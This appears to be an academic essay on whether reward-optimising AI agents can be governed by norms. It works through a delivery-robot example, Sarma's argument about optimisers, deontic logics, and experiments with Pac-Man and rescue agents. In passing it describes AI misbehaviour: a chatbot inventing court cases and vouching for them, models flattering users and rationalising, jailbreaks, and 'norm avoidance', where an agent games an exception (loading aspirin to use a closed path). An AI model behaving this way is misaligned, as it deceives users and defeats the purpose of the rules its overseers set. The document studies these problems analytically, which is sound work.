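Suppose a crossing has a deontic weight of −1 and the robot rounds expected weights to the nearest tenth. Route A keeps its −1, and no number of parcels can make up for it. Route E has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so it ties with route B on weight and beats it on deliveries. The expected weight from gusts of wind also rounds to zero, so the robot no longer gives up three parcels a day because of them.

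Rounding the expectation works better than ignoring small probabilities, because it accounts for how bad the violation would be. A 1 per cent chance of straying onto the path 50 times has an expected weight of −0.5, which doesn't round to zero. The method also gives sensible results when every option is risky. If one route has a 61 per cent chance of a crossing and another has 60 per cent, both expected weights round to −0.6, and the robot takes the route with more deliveries. Under a strict priority, it would always take the second route.

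The accumulation of small risks remains a problem. Barrington suggests using a finer unit once the agent has taken some risks, which would make it more cautious as the year went on. He leaves the choice of unit to the context. That may be unavoidable, but it means parcels can justify some risk of a violation, and someone has to decide how much.

An agent that rounds in this way doesn't maximise expected value. Barrington illustrates this with Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in place, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he would be killing Amber, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten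 her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk of killing her rounds to zero, so he should fire for the chance of saving many people.

This violates the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of independence, under which Ronnie shouldn't fire without knowing which case he is in if he shouldn't fire in either case. Barrington finds the result plausible for an absolutist, because only under uncertainty can the benefit count in favor of firing without the duty forbidding it. The result is still uncomfortable, because checking the chamber would lead Ronnie not to fire whatever he found, so if he ought to fire, he has a reason not to look.

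Ronnie's duty breaks the axioms, but even an absolutist duty can be written into a reward if the reward function responds to the risk of an act as well as its result. The axioms concern preferences over outcomes, whereas Barrington proposes to reward agents for the risks they take too. In his example, a painkiller would cure a patient's headache but has a 50 per cent chance of killing her. Trainers would punish the system for prescribing the drug even when it worked. He also suggests training a separate module that vetoes unacceptably risky acts.

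The designer could handle each of the more tractable duties by expanding what the reward depends on. When parcels were not enough, the designer could add the robot's own crossings, then its memory of earlier steps, then the risk of the act. If there is no limit on what can be added, fitting these duties into one reward proves very little, since a reward of 1 for doing whatever the dutiful agent does will reproduce any deterministic policy.

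### Same choices, different violations

A reward may reproduce a dutiful agent's choices without reproducing the status of the options the agent rejects. Abel and colleagues make a related point about a textbook grid with a goal in one corner and a fire next to it. Describing the task only as reaching the goal as fast as possible doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. Neither agent is optimal, but most designers would consider the first much worse.

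Two robots both take route B. The first delivers as many parcels as it can under a rule to keep off the closed path. The second has no such rule but loses three points each time it crosses the path. As we saw, this penalty makes route A a smaller failure than route C. If route B becomes unavailable, the first robot therefore switches to route C and the second to route A.

A higher penalty can make them agree again. The penalty has to exceed 12 before every lawful option, including staying in the depot all day with no deliveries, ranks above route A. A penalty of just over 2 was enough to get the right choice among the three routes, so ordering the rejected options correctly takes about six times as much.

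Even then, the scores don't determine where the violations begin. With a penalty of 13, route B scores 10, route C 7, the depot 0 and route A −1. Someone who saw only these scores would hardly guess that route A is forbidden and the depot is permitted, since they are one point apart, while the depot and route C, both permitted, are seven apart.

The rubbish game has the same feature. With a weight of 7.1, the policy of using the bin scores about 2.29, and the policy that risks hitting the other agent falls about 1.17 short of it. With a weight of 20, using the bin is still the best policy, and the policy that only avoids hitting the other agent falls about 1.56 short, although it violates no norm. So a policy that violates a norm can have a smaller shortfall than one that doesn't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can tell the two cases apart because they wrote the penalties for breaking norms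 and the rewards for praiseworthy acts as separate functions before adding them together. Vamplew and colleagues claim that turning a vector into a single number always takes away some of an agent's abilities. In this game, it takes away the information about whether a shortfall involves a violation.

A defender of the single reward could add a cutoff. In their 2021 paper, Abel and colleagues consider a looser standard for expressing a task, under which acceptable policies may have different scores as long as all of them are within some margin of the best and every unacceptable policy scores lower. With a penalty of 13 and a margin of 10, the depot and routes B and C are acceptable and route A is not, which restores the original distinction. But the margin is separate from the reward function, and a robot can maximise its reward without using the margin.

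The designer could also write a reward that only separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Skalse and Abate use such a reward to prove their result about mixtures, giving 0 for every acceptable action and −1 for every other. An agent falls short of the maximum under this reward only if it takes an unacceptable action. But routes B and C both score 0, so the robot has no reason to deliver ten parcels instead of seven.

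Even if two agents would choose alike from every possible set of options, the status of the options they reject affects what people may reasonably demand afterwards. Suppose roadworks leave only routes that cross the path, and both robots take the one with the fewest crossings. By the second robot's reward, the shortfall is zero, so there is nothing to explain. If the council's rule makes no exception for roadworks, the first robot has broken it, and the company may owe the council an explanation even though neither robot could have chosen better.

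## Whether a system built to optimise can be governed by norms

An inspector can use the council's rule to judge both the robot that follows it and the robot that merely loses points for crossings. But judging an agent by a norm doesn't show that the norm influences what the agent does. Sarma gives the example of a recording and a witness, which may both provide a court with the sentence "The defendant was at the scene". The court can check both for accuracy, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. Sarma claims that every system that only optimises is like the recording, in that people can evaluate it against norms but no norm can govern it, however many values it has.

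The main target of the argument is large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), American lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. According to Sarma, the chatbot produced the text that its training had made most likely, without lying or malfunctioning, and the lawyers mistook this text for testimony.

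### Two conditions

Sarma uses "norm" more narrowly than most of the people discussed so far. A rule specifies in advance what it forbids, as the footpath closure does. Engineers can therefore program a rule such as "never print this phrase" as a filter. A norm such as "don't assert what your evidence doesn't support" also applies in situations nobody foresaw, and no finite list of rules can replace it.

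A system must meet two conditions to be governed by norms, and Sarma considers them jointly sufficient. The first is *incommensurability*, which means that the system treats some boundaries as prohibitions rather than as weights it can trade against other things. The second is *apophatic responsiveness* (from the Greek word for denial), which means that the system can stop as soon as an alarm signals a threat to such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

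Sarma argues that the alarm must work without reasoning, as pain does when it makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing power, so its processes will sometimes fail, and something has to detect the failures. A monitor that reasons relies on the capacity that may be failing, so it would need a monitor of its own, which would need another, and so on. An engineering analogue of the alarm is the watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its software hangs.

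Optimisers supposedly fail both conditions. Suppose accuracy adds 100 points to a chatbot's reward. The chatbot will give up accuracy if that adds 101 points of user satisfaction. It also never really stops, because it always selects the output with the highest score. If a boundary lowers one output's score enough, the chatbot selects the next best.

Whether the chatbot in the example would ever give up accuracy depends on the numbers. Satisfaction normally contributes 10 points, and if that is also the most it can contribute, the chatbot will never have a reason to give up accuracy. A large enough penalty can keep the delivery robot off the footpath for the same reason. Sarma would answer that accuracy is still only a heavy weight, because the chatbot would trade it away if satisfaction could contribute more. That may be true, but it concerns situations the chatbot will never face, so nothing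 it does could confirm it.

### Training and running

Developers usually train chatbots in three stages. A model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. People then rank samples of its output, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their rankings and gives each text a score. Finally, the developers adjust the first model until it produces texts with high scores. Sarma points out that gradient descent, the method they use to adjust it, can only improve a single number. Developers therefore have to combine accuracy, politeness and safety into one number before the model can learn from them.

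Training optimises a language model for reward, but the trained model doesn't necessarily maximise reward when it runs. In the standard design, the reward model is used only during training. When the language model runs, it computes a probability for each possible next token and typically draws one at random according to those probabilities. This procedure doesn't require it to compare answers by the reward they would have earned.

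Suppose the company trains the delivery robot with a penalty of three points per boundary crossing, and the robot ends up with a stored list of turns that follows route B. The next day, the company decides that each parcel on route A is worth a thousand points. The robot still takes route B, because no step of its program looks up the value of a parcel. A second robot, which recalculates the totals every morning, switches to route A. The same reward function could have produced either robot, so knowing the reward function isn't enough to tell whether a robot will cross the boundary for enough points.

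Both cases involved a trade-off, but the first robot's was made during training. If the penalty had been one point, the company would have got a list of turns for route A. Sarma is therefore right that a trained boundary depends on how heavily the designers weighted it, but that doesn't mean the finished robot would cross it for more parcels.

By definition, the thesis applies only to systems in which maximising an objective function determines every internal step and every output. If this requires only that the system's behaviour maximise some function, every system qualifies, because one can always define a function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the system does. Sarma rejects this kind of redescription for people. Some neuroscientists describe the brain as constantly minimising free energy, and Sarma replies that such a theory can describe any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, if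 one assumes suitable prior expectations. The same reply can be made for language models. If the definition instead requires the system to choose by comparing scores, someone has to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it qualifies.

Sarma's main evidence that language models lack the conditions is that they agree with users' false statements, invent facts, and give reasons that played no part in their conclusions. But people also flatter, bluff and rationalise, and Sarma treats these as failures to use a capacity that people have. A model's flattery doesn't by itself show that it lacks the capacity, because the model may flatter because the people who ranked its answers liked flattery.

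Much the same is true of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. On Sarma's account, a jailbreak changes the situation so that complying scores higher than refusing. But a guard who lets in a man with a forged pass has failed to recognise an intruder, not traded security for something else. A model that takes a request for dangerous instructions to be part of a novel may be making a similar mistake.

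### Priorities and exchange rates

Sarma denies that giving a system several objectives helps. Under a lexical priority, where the system never trades a higher value for a lower one, it must at some point stop improving its first objective and turn to the second. The point where it stops supposedly shows how much of the first objective it will trade for the second.

That describes priorities with a threshold fairly well. The robot will accept a little more risk in return for parcels below the threshold, but not above it, however many parcels are offered. Under a strict priority, which has no threshold, it will never make that trade. Debreu's result shows that a strict priority over a continuous range can't be represented on any numerical scale, so it is hard to see how it could contain a hidden exchange rate.

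Another method discards every dominated option and then picks from the remainder, which engineers call the *Pareto front*. Sarma says that the final pick relies on an implicit exchange rate. That rate need not be constant. The company with a permit for one crossing a day wanted route A because of the permit, and no fixed rate per crossing could explain that choice.

### Stopping as an option

Sarma illustrates the second condition with an aeroplane in a storm whose instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating from meaningless readings. The human pilot interrupts the process because continuing would be impermissible, not because "suspend" scored higher than "continue".

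Designers could add stopping to the list of actions. With a high enough penalty, the robot already prefers staying in the depot to taking route A, and language models can decline a request or end an answer early. Sarma replies that such a system stops only because stopping scores best, so a higher reward would get it moving again. But this repeats the first condition, because the objection is now that more reward could outweigh the system's reason for stopping, rather than that an optimiser can't stop.

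Designers could also put the decision to stop outside the comparison of scores. For example, the robot's program might have two lines:

1. If the next stretch of road is closed, stop and call the dispatcher.
2. Otherwise, continue along the route with the most deliveries.

Sarma gives two criteria for a genuine alarm. It must be triggered by detecting a boundary rather than by comparing rewards, and it must interrupt the process directly rather than adjust the process's settings. The first line of this program meets both criteria. Sarma still classes safety filters as external management, and holds that the need for a filter only confirms what the optimiser lacks. Sarma reaches the same verdict on GRACE, a recent design by Jahn and colleagues that separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals.

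Whether a filter is external depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The two lines run on the same robot, and one could equally call pain external to the part of the brain that plans. Sarma describes the alarm by what it does and leaves open how it is built, so it is hard to disqualify the first line for being a separate component. Sarma concedes in an appendix that when a system combines an optimiser with other parts, engineers have to examine the particular design to see whether those parts amount to an alarm. The thesis then rules out only systems that consist entirely of an optimiser. A robot that just picks the largest of three totals is such a system, but a robot with a working check for closed roads may not be.

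A better objection to the two-line program is that it recognises only the closures on its list. An agent that understood why the council closes paths would also keep out of a playground that nobody had thought to list. But this demand conflicts with the regress argument. Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim takes judgement, as Sarma acknowledges in defining evidential warrant, and something like a pain reflex cannot supply it. An alarm that could recognise violations in new situations would need sophisticated capacities, which can fail, so it would need a monitor too. The regress is less worrying than it looks, though, because a monitor can be useful even if it sometimes fails, as watchdog timers do.

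### Whether people meet the conditions

The argument might seem to show that norms can't govern people either, since people chase money and status. Sarma answers that evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction but didn't produce creatures that calculate how to have the most descendants. It produced mechanisms with their own logic, some of which let us override our urges. An executive pursuing higher earnings can therefore stop when the next step would violate a norm, even if she often fails to.

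This is plausible, but something similar could be true of a trained network. Training selects for reward, but the mechanism it produces may or may not calculate reward. For example, the simulated mouse ran to the corner although its designers had rewarded it for reaching cheese. If selection for a single quantity didn't turn people into maximisers of that quantity, training on a single quantity isn't enough to show that a network is one.

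People's boundaries are probably also open to trade-offs. Most people who think lying is wrong would lie to save a life. According to Sarma, a system that gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had a boundary, "only high-weighted preferences". Taken strictly, this would mean that most honest people have no norm against lying. The norm could include an exception for lies that save lives, but that exception exists because so much is at stake, which makes the norm hard to distinguish from a high-weighted preference for honesty.

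Sarma also warns that professionals who have to check a machine's output under time pressure may become optimisers themselves, and may eventually lose the capacity to stop. If two doctors both approve a doubtful diagnosis to meet their quota, the one who still has qualms violates a medical norm, but the one who has lost hers after years of quotas would count as an instrument that no norm governs. Few patients would accept that the second doctor had done nothing wrong.

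### Persons without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, are more optimistic about what machines could become. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two *moral powers* counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which includes being able to revise one's view of what is worth pursuing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine without feelings could in principle have both.

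A sense of justice is close to what Sarma means by being governed by norms, and both papers hold that current AI systems lack it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a language model alone will ever have the two powers, and they don't expect later models to develop them unless developers deliberately choose architecture and training with that aim. The powers would also have to last, since Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes is therefore a poor candidate.

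Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think training is one way a machine might acquire a sense of justice, whereas Sarma thinks that training on a single number rules this out. A system trained on one number need not maximise it afterwards, so Sarma's argument doesn't show that it is impossible, but this doesn't mean anyone knows how to train a machine to have a sense of justice.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call for research into how far AI systems have progressed towards the two powers. They don't yet offer a test, but they assume that partial progress is possible and that researchers could detect it. Sarma denies both, holding that a system either has the capacity or lacks it, and that outside observers can establish only its absence. Even the claim that they can establish its absence seems too strong, because if people can have the capacity and fail to use it, an observed failure doesn't show that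 a machine lacks it.

An agent with one fixed objective might have more trouble with the second power than with the first. It could learn to apply fair terms of cooperation. But Sripada's argument suggests that it could never revise its basic view of what is worth pursuing, because its reward function determines which revisions count as improvements.

### What is owed after a violation

Engineers who give agents explicit norms also have to decide what an agent should do once it has broken one. A duty that takes effect when the agent violates another duty is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. If the delivery robot has strayed onto the closed footpath, for instance, it ought to leave by the nearest exit. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963):

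- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

These statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic can't represent them that way. Write O for "it ought to be that", g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them":

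O(g),  O(g → t),  ¬g → O(¬t),  ¬g

The first two formulas imply O(t), because in this logic anything that follows from obligations is also obligatory. The last two imply O(¬t). So Jones both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours, which is a contradiction in this logic. Writing the second statement as g → O(t) avoids the contradiction but makes the statement trivially true, because Jones doesn't go and in standard logic a conditional with a false first half is always true.

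A ranking can easily handle the case. Going after telling the neighbours is best, and staying at home after promising to come is worst. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, the best remaining option is to say nothing. This favours thinking in terms of shortfall, since a bare list of forbidden acts gives no guidance to someone who is going to commit one of them anyway.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a method that gives a learning agent a second reward function based on a set of norms. At each step, an automated theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the agent's action. If they do, the agent loses a fixed number of points. Designers therefore don't have to work out which actions to punish in which situations. The agent combines the two rewards, either in a weighted sum or by giving compliance priority.

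Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food pellets and avoids a ghost. After swallowing a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The norms prohibited this indirectly, by requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent and specifying that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more. In some tests, a supervising program also removed forbidden moves during play.

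| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Supervision during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties and supervision | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The penalties reduced the eating of ghosts to a sixth of what it had been but didn't end it. Supervision alone ended it but greatly lowered the score, because the agent had learned to play without the norms and had not planned for them. Neufeld compares the agent to a self-driving car that discovers only at the gate that a road is private and has to turn back. Combining the two worked best, with one accidental violation in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man collided with a ghost just as he swallowed the special pellet. The weighted sum and the priority gave identical results.

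Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty, so the policies with the smallest total stay the same. But in a weighted sum, the weight on the second reward has to be large enough.

The method can't handle Jones's case. He can do only one thing at a time, so his duty to go makes every alternative forbidden. The prover marks both staying home silently and staying home after promising to come as forbidden, and both get the same punishment, so an agent in his position would have no incentive to avoid the false promise. Neufeld suggests that penalties may have to depend on how much of the set of norms an action violates.

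In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026), every norm has a weight, and the agent picks the decision that minimises the total weight of the norms it violates. For example, a man's duty to go might have a weight of 5, his duty to tell the neighbours if he goes a weight of 1, and his duty not to tell them if he doesn't go a weight of 2.

| What Jones does | Norms violated | Total |
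|---|---|---|
| Tells them and goes | None | 0 |
| Goes unannounced | To tell them if he goes | 1 |
| Stays at home, says nothing | To go | 5 |
| Stays at home after promising to come | To go, and not to tell them if he doesn't | 7 |

For any positive weights, staying at home after a false promise is worse than staying at home silently. Other comparisons depend on the weights. If telling the neighbours mattered more than going, Jones would do better to stay at home silently than to turn up unannounced. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that designers must choose the weights with care when several norms interact.

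An agent of this kind has a single objective, to minimise the total weight of violations. It would fail Sarma's first condition because enough minor violations can outweigh a major one. Yet the logic can still represent violations. If a flooded road prevents Jones from going, his best option is to stay at home and say nothing. He has no shortfall, but the middle column still lists a violated norm. That information comes from the list of norms, and keeping only the totals would lose it.

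"Doxastic" means "concerning belief", and the logic also covers norms that depend on what an agent believes. Suppose an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move to the right. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids this if a cyclist is there. The car can't tell whether there is one. Engesser and Ciabattoni have it assume the worst, so it stays where it is and accepts a violation of weight 1. If there is no cyclist, the car has broken a norm by making the best choice given its information, much like the courier with the outdated map.

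They then reword the norms. The car must now move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. If it can't rule one out, it must not move right. The car again stays where it is, but this time it violates no norm. A record of the car's movements would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the car had violated a norm.

### Escaping a norm by making it inapplicable

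An agent can also satisfy a norm to the letter and defeat its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance*. He noticed it while testing an agent that learns by trial and error, supervised by programs that argue about which norms apply. His everyday example is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which observers attribute in part to people wanting an excuse to go outside. In a version of Pac-Man, the player may eat a ghost only to protect himself, when an orange one is next to him. Eating ghosts earns points, so he has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.

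The delivery robot could do the same. Suppose the council lets robots use the closed footpath when they are carrying medicine. The robot learns to put a packet of aspirin in its hold every morning and then takes route A. It delivers the maximum number of parcels and never violates the rule.

Alcaraz's formula for violations explains why a simple count misses this:

violation = min(0, C − D)

C is −1 if the agent does what the norm normally forbids, and D is −1 if an exception has defeated the norm. Each is otherwise 0. Crossing without medicine gives C − D = −1 − 0 = −1, which is a violation. Crossing with the aspirin gives −1 − (−1) = 0, which is not a violation.

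To detect the trick, Alcaraz has the agent learn how likely each of its actions is to lead to an exception. If it picks an action that makes an exception more likely than some alternative would have, it is *responsible* for defeating the norm. The system records this and can later count the crossing against the agent. Under this test, the robot is responsible if it loads the aspirin, but not if the dispatcher does. Alcaraz also wants to excuse an agent that had no other way to complete a legitimate task, such as delivering medicine a patient had ordered. His test environments vary three things: whether the agent or something else brings about the exception, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal it can reach only by defeating the norm.

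He would not apply the same standard to people. Dog lovers have a right to adopt a dog, and it would be unfair to ban adoptions because some owners have ulterior motives. He thinks machines have no rights and should behave ideally as well as permissibly. This standard is stricter than the norm itself. A council that objected to the aspirin could reasonably be told to rewrite its exception.

Norm avoidance clearly shows that an agent can score perfectly on a norm without respecting it. But it isn't evidence that norms can't govern an agent, since people who adopt dogs to get around a lockdown are as capable of following norms as anyone else. The remedy also has limits, because responsibility for defeating a norm is one more quantity for the agent to learn about, and an agent that looks for gaps in the norms might also find gaps in the definition of responsibility.

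### Rescue robots with and without norms

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle that may depart from its orders on moral grounds. A user orders the vehicle to rescue one of five victims on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The vehicle can carry two victims at once and must reach each victim within 45 units of time. The grid also has five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and each move into a hazard cell counts as a norm violation.

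The *Amoral* agent heads straight for the assigned victim. The *Utilitarian* agent makes detours for other victims nearby. It scores a situation by adding 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each victim on board, and subtracting 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and exposure to hazards. The *Deontic* agent carries out its order but replaces any move into a hazard zone with a safer one. The *Utilitarian-Deontic* and *Dutiful* agents both combine these two designs, but the *Dutiful* agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

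All five agents faced the same 1,000 random scenarios, first with a penalty of five extra units of time for each move into a hazard cell. The Deontic agent rescued the assigned victim in 81.3% of the scenarios. The Amoral agent did so in only 72.6%, even though rescuing that victim is its only goal. The Utilitarian agent entered hazard zones most often, followed by the Amoral agent. The Deontic agent and the two designs that build on it never entered one.

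It would be easy to conclude that respecting norms makes an agent better at its job. But Muñoz-Avila and colleagues trace the difference to the time penalty. The Amoral agent took short cuts that cost more time than they saved, so a better planner with no norms would have avoided many of the hazards too. When the researchers removed the time penalty but still counted moves into hazard zones as violations, the order reversed:

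| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

Avoiding hazards now cost the Deontic agent 189 assigned rescues in 1,000 scenarios. This is the more informative experiment, because the norm and the task finally pull in different directions. (Whether a rescue vehicle ought to avoid smoke and floods at that price is another matter.)

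The Utilitarian agent's results are weaker evidence about maximising than its name suggests. It accepts a detour if picking up the extra victim would raise the score, without checking whether the assigned victim will die in the meantime, although a death deducts 100 points. Looking further ahead might have prevented many of its failures. In the second experiment, the Dutiful agent also rescued more victims in total than the Utilitarian-Deontic agent, 1.540 on average against 1.361. Because protecting the assignment also saved more lives, the experiment doesn't separate loyalty to a commitment from better planning.

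### What violation counts can show

An agent may commit no violations because it had nothing to gain from one, because violations carried a large penalty, or because its program excluded forbidden moves before comparing scores. Removing the time penalty partly rules out the first explanation, because the Deontic agent then followed the norm at the expense of its task. It doesn't rule out the second, because an agent that lost 10,000 points for each hazard cell would probably have avoided hazards just as reliably.

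Researchers could raise the reward for violating a norm until the agent violates it, which would show roughly how large a reward outweighs the norm. If the agent never does, the reward needed may be larger than any they offered. For the rescue agents, it is quicker to read the decision rule. In the program that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe, the Dutiful agent makes a detour only if the detour is allowed, leaves enough time for the assigned victim and raises the score. The first requirement is a strict limit, because no increase in the score can make up for failing it. Reading the rule shows this without running any scenarios, but no such rule is available to read for a large neural network.

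An agent can have a limit without being governed by a norm in Sarma's sense or having Rawls's sense of justice, as when a fence keeps a robot off the footpath. One way to learn more is to repeal the norm. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the trained agents went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent without norms. They had been avoiding ghosts because of the norm, not because it was good play. But the permission also removed the penalty, so an agent that only maximised its score would have changed in the same way.

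A more revealing test would put an agent in a situation its designers had not foreseen and check whether it recognises what the norm requires there, limits the damage after a violation, and leaves a convenient exception unused. This would distinguish an agent that grasps the purpose of a norm from one that has only learned where the penalties are. The test would work only on an agent that had not trained on it, because designers could reward each of these responses too.

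## Standards that come from outside the agent's objective

People rarely check whether a thing understands the purpose of a norm before they say it has failed. A vending machine that takes a coin and drops nothing has failed, although it understands nothing about vending. If a standard can come from outside, as the council's footpath rule does, even a perfect maximiser can fail, because its objective may not match the standard. But if the council banned dandelions from the path, few people would say that a dandelion growing there had done wrong. Anyone who relies on outside standards therefore has to explain why a particular standard applies to the robot, and whether the failure is the robot's own or somebody else's. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in the history that produced an agent, in what keeps it alive, in the purposes of the people it acts for, and in the practices of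 a community.

### Function

A heart that pumps too weakly is a bad heart, whatever its owner wants. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), base this kind of judgement on evolutionary history. People have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors to survive and have children. The heart's function is therefore to pump, not to make a thumping noise. A heart malfunctions when it can't do what natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing. Something can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most sperm never reach an egg, for example, but reaching one is still their function. Biologists also use such standards to explain events. In examples from Bauer (2015), a fawn's poor hiding explains why an eagle caught it, and birds fly into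 windows because they mistake glass for open space.

A bird that hits a window may have nothing wrong with its eyes. They work in a way that served its ancestors well, but its ancestors never met glass. A maximiser can fail in the same way. Suppose the company tries out many route-choosing programs, keeps the ones that make money and deletes the rest. It keeps a program that picks the route with the most parcels, because routes with more parcels usually make more money. Then fuel prices triple, and route A starts to lose money. The program still picks the route with the most parcels every morning without error, but it no longer makes money, which is what the company kept it for.

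For artefacts, the purposes of designers and users take the place of natural selection. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that the same physical object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another.

Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in naming particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. On this account, trained machines have functions too, because training preserves the internal settings that have the right effects and changes the others.

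Butlin distinguishes functions, which even a heart can have, from goals, which only whole systems can have. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has the function of labelling pictures but no goal. In training, it received the correct label after each answer, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. A reinforcement learning agent receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. It can therefore learn to do things for the sake of what they lead to, and Butlin thinks this is what gives a system goals.

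*Q-learning*, one of the standard methods, shows how such learning works. The agent keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken in the direction of this error:

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward for the step, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose the delivery robot can leave the depot at once and deliver 7 parcels, or charge for an hour first and then deliver 12. Charging earns no reward by itself. But once the robot has learned that it can deliver 12 parcels with a full battery, the error for charging is 0 + 12 − 0 = 12, taking γ as 1 and the old estimate as zero. Its estimate of the value of charging rises with each repetition until it passes 7, and the robot then charges first because of the deliveries that charging makes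 possible.

By this test, the simplest version of the delivery robot has no goals. It compares the stored totals 12, 10 and 7 but has learned nothing, and Butlin denies that systems are agents if they only plan with a model their programmers gave them. Learning the totals by trying each route wouldn't be enough either, because the choice on one morning doesn't change the options on the next. Butlin also excludes a robot trained to copy another robot's choices. It would behave exactly like the original, but its training took no account of consequences. If one of these robots took the wrong route, the company would need to repair it, but no agent would have failed to reach its goal.

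Two machines with identical behaviour can differ in this way, which may seem odd. Butlin accepts the even odder consequence that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't at first be an agent.

Relying on history does lead to a sensible judgment of the simulated mouse that ran to the corner of its maze. Its habit survived training only because it usually led to cheese. Judged by that history, the mouse fails whenever the corner has no cheese, however efficiently it gets there.

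This failure is still closer to a shortfall than to a violation. Butlin uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of correctness or of better and worse performance. A goal of getting more reward makes some runs better than others without forbidding any. Functions are a little more like norms that can be violated, because doctors sort hearts into working and defective ones, but a defective heart isn't an agent and hasn't done anything wrong.

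### Self-maintenance

Living things seem subject to a standard that nobody gave them, since some conditions kill them. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the quantities on which an organism's survival depends, such as body temperature, its *essential variables*. The organism survives as long as these variables stay within certain limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde define an agent as an organisation that maintains itself and regulates its dealings with its environment according to norms that arise from the conditions of its own survival.

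If crossing the limit means instant death, however, nothing can ever break the norm and recover. Barandiaran and Egbert built a model that allows for recovery. It describes a primitive cell by a single variable A, the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism. These chemicals turn food into more of themselves, and they also decay. If F is the concentration of food, A changes at this rate:

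−0.075 A³ + 0.5 F A² − A

The middle term is growth from food and the last term is decay. The first term is the growth reaction running backwards, which matters mainly when A is high. With F fixed at 1.4, the rate is zero when A is 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. The cell grows when A is between the two higher values and shrinks until nothing is left when A is below 1.76.

| A | Rate of change when F = 1.4 | Food level at which A would hold steady |
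|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.38 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 | 1.56 |
| 2.0 | +0.20 | 1.30 |
| 7.0 | +1.58 | 1.34 |

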